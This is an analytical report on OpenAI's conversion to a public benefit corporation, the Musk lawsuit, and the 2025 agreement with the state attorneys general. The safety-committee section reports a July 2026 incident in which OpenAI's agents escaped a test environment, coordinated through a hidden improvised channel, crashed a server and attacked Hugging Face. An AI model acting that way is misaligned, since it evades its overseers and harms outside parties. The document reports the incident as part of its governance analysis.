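Anthropic and OpenAI would have different origins even if their governance were identical. Anthropic raised money from investors who expected a return, while OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit and took $137 million in cash donations, plus free and discounted computing.

When a nonprofit becomes a for-profit business, its assets must continue to serve the public and "not fall into private hands," according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*, a guide to such changes in health care. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This is why opponents of the plan also wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A company founded as a PBC, such as Anthropic, does not have these obligations, so OpenAI could not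 settle the matter by pointing to Anthropic.

OpenAI's position was that the nonprofit had to keep the fair value of its stake. The nonprofit would exchange that stake for shares worth far more than donors had given, and become one of the best-funded charities in history. This might be a good answer for a charity that existed to relieve poverty, since money can buy what such a charity is meant to provide.

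OpenAI's nonprofit had a more unusual purpose, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Control of a leading AI company serves that purpose directly, and grants for health care and education are not a substitute for that control. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that the original plan gave the nonprofit "no explicit connection to AI safety or security." The argument from the nonprofit's purpose is the strongest part of the case for nonprofit control because it doesn't depend on Altman's honesty or on what anyone told recruits.

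OpenAI could still reply that controlling a company that has run out of money is worth nothing. Its Charter says that OpenAI cannot fulfill its mission through policy and safety advocacy alone. If investors would not fund a company under nonprofit control, the nonprofit would have to choose between controlling a minor laboratory and holding a large stake in a major one. But OpenAI seems to have overstated the problem. When OpenAI reversed course in May 2025, Altman said only that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company," according to Fortune.

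### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees' request in her order on the motions to dismiss. She wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help the court understand the legal issues before it.

The stage of the case explains this. Defendants who ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit argue that it would fail even if the plaintiff's allegations were all true. The judge therefore generally assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a legal claim. Additional facts from other people, even if accurate, do not help the judge decide that.

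Gonzalez Rogers made no finding on the account Markov and the others gave, so her refusal does not show whether she believed them. Their account was also untested, because OpenAI's lawyers had no occasion to cross-examine them. The parties normally present the facts to a court through their own evidence, and Musk's lawyers could still call former employees as witnesses.

She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, that also argued for nonprofit control. The order does not compare the two briefs, but the different result probably reflects their timing and content. Encode filed when Musk was asking for a preliminary injunction, an order to halt the restructuring until the trial. For that decision a judge does look at evidence and considers the public interest, which was Encode's subject. Encode also had no inside knowledge of OpenAI and mostly argued about policy,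 whereas the former employees gave first-hand accounts of meetings, memos and promises, which probably made their brief less useful to the judge.

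## How the restructuring and the lawsuit turned out

Gonzalez Rogers kept the former employees' brief out of Musk's lawsuit, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California were also reviewing the restructuring, and either could have blocked it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened her review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California worked with her.

### Public pressure and the reversal of May 2025

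In April 2025 opponents of the December plan published an open letter to both attorneys general. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, led the effort. Not For Private Gain (2025) lists ten former OpenAI employees among the signers, five of whom had also joined the brief: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. Markov is not on the list, and his reasons are unknown. Other signers included Lessig and three Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

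The signers made much the same case as the brief, which they cited in a footnote. They added that the attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public while it controlled the company. Under the December plan, only shareholders could have sued the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, and shareholders had a financial reason to want it neglected.

They also found a gap in OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found the profit caps unfamiliar. That was a reason to drop the caps, but it did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

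On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, which would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC). In an accompanying letter, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock," which meant that the profit caps would probably be removed. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the PBC and be a large shareholder in it.

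Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Obsolete objected that if OpenAI no longer expected such enormous profits, the caps would never apply and investors would have no reason to mind them. This is a good objection because the caps allowed investors to earn up to 100 times their money. Anyone who wanted them removed must have seen some chance of earning more, and even a small chance could be worth a lot.

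Markov welcomed the reversal in a post that Obsolete quotes, calling it "a win for the broader public" whatever OpenAI's motives were. He regretted that it came only after public pressure and the involvement of the attorneys general. He wrote that the same decision in December would have "looked like principle," but that OpenAI now seemed to have been "dragged kicking and screaming." He said critics would be watching "to make sure nonprofit control remains more than just words on paper."

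Delaware officials agreed with him about the pressure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They had an interest in taking credit, but their power to block the plan makes the explanation credible.

Hedley was less sure that this was a win, and asked whether OpenAI's commercial goals would stay legally subordinate to its mission and who would own the technology. These questions mattered because "control" can mean anything from running a company to choosing its board.

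### The deal of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

Hedley and Tyler Whitmer, of the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, gave a mixed verdict. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they and two other signers called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the December plan. Their comparison includes these points:

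| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole company | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Choice of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

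Markov's test was whether the nonprofit's control would be more than words on paper. Applying that test to this deal means asking, for each term, whether the nonprofit gained a power it can use and whether it has used it.

### Choosing and removing directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Both powers come from special Class N shares and do not depend on the size of the Foundation's financial stake. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that carry votes on directors.

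Other shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The holdings that OpenAI gives in OpenAI's *Our structure* show how hard this would have been when the deal closed:

- votes needed: 66.7%
- all shareholders except the Foundation: 74%
- all shareholders except the Foundation and Microsoft: 47%

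Holders of about 90% of the other shares, including Microsoft, would have had to agree, and the Foundation would then have chosen the replacements. A determined Foundation board could therefore use its power over the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) later rated OpenAI compliant on this term but questioned whether the Foundation exercised its control in practice.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

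The main reason for doubt is that the Foundation's directors would mostly be removing themselves from the PBC's board. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on that board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance."

The directors who sit on both boards owe their duty to the mission and the public when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the PBC they must also weigh shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. This is a serious conflict, and the attorneys general addressed it only modestly, by requiring annual training on the difference between the two roles.

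They also required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the PBC's board. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

This clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not qualify. But even OpenAI Report Card, a hostile review published in October 2026, counts the appointment as meeting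 the requirement, while calling it the bare minimum.

Choosing a newcomer still mattered, because no existing director had to leave the PBC's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had also announced two directors who would sit on both boards: David Vélez, the head of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY. The overlap therefore went from seven of eight directors to nine of eleven.

Christiano is unlikely to be a docile director. On the day of his appointment, he posted *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), in which he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally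 verifiable behavior and results."

Some other directors' independence is less clear. A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, but the board decides whether a director's outside interests matter. Not For Private Gain noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner, according to OpenAI Report Card.

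### Safety decisions

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." This rule goes well beyond the usual duty of a PBC's directors to balance the mission with stockholders' interests. The rule does not expressly cover other decisions where profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue.

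The Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The PBC also had to sign a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. OpenAI has not published that contract.

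Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, had held up others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that part of the nonprofit's control works. But the quoted testimony gives no dates, and the committee had these powers by September 2024, so some or all of the delays may have come before the deal. The delays were also an easier test of that control because, by Kolter's account, managers didn't resist them.

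The committee faced a harder test in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts what happened:

- From May, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through a channel they had improvised. About 1,200 of them eventually shared more than 70,000 messages and files.
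- On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required."
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

The committee has authority over model development as well as release, so it could have intervened before the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

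Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may be considered. The incident alone is weak evidence of noncompliance, since staff can misjudge a danger without thinking about profit. It is a stronger reason to ask whether a committee of part-time directors learns of problems in time to use its powers.

The Foundation could address this by asking for staff. The PBC must give it the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong power, but the Foundation appears to have made little use of it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI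 that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

### The Charter

The PBC must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left out the promise to assist a safer competitor. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still included that promise in September, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it.

This promise is the least enforceable of the terms. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not. OpenAI has not said how it would carry the promise out. The Foundation's directors could still insist on it through their power over the PBC's board, but the deal gives them no other way to enforce it.

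### What the Foundation owns

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

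It is hard to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price for giving up all profits above the caps, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the details of the caps or the terms of the warrant. The warrant also gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor fast growth, even though its safety committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary.

The Foundation has begun to use its wealth for grants. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. One billion dollars is about 0.5% of its stake, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September.

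New investment can reduce the Foundation's percentage without affecting its Class N powers. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, a 26% stake would have shrunk to:

26% × 730 ÷ (730 + 110) ≈ 22.6%

The investment also weakens OpenAI's original case for ending nonprofit control, because three large companies committed $110 billion to OpenAI even though a nonprofit appoints its board. They might have refused under the old structure, which capped their returns and gave the nonprofit much wider control.

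### Enforcement by the attorneys general

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the agreements. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights. These powers are usable, but they belong to the states, and what is said in the meetings is not public.

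Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI," and Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom." California has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI Report Card.

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. The PBC had not published one by September, when Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover how the committee had used its authority, what resources the committee had received, and the promise to assist a competitor.

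### The verdict

Musk's lawsuit ended in the trial court on May 18, 2026, without a ruling on OpenAI's promises. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

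Musk had asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. The ruling left the October deal in place. It also removed the threat to Markov's OpenAI equity, if he still held it.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but it is unclear whether Musk has appealed. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline passed was a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

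The ruling does not stop the attorneys general from acting. In the agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General reserved all rights, and the office's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given accurate and complete information.

### The planned share listing

By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force. The existing terms offer some protection because the PBC can't weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval, and the attorneys general would get advance notice.

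A listing could still weaken the Foundation's position. Without allies, the Foundation would need more than a third of the votes to stop other shareholders from removing a director, and it had only 26% even before the 2026 investment. Each new sale of shares would make it more dependent on allies such as Microsoft. If the listing required the Foundation's approval, its board would decide, and nine of the eleven directors on that board also serve the company selling the shares.
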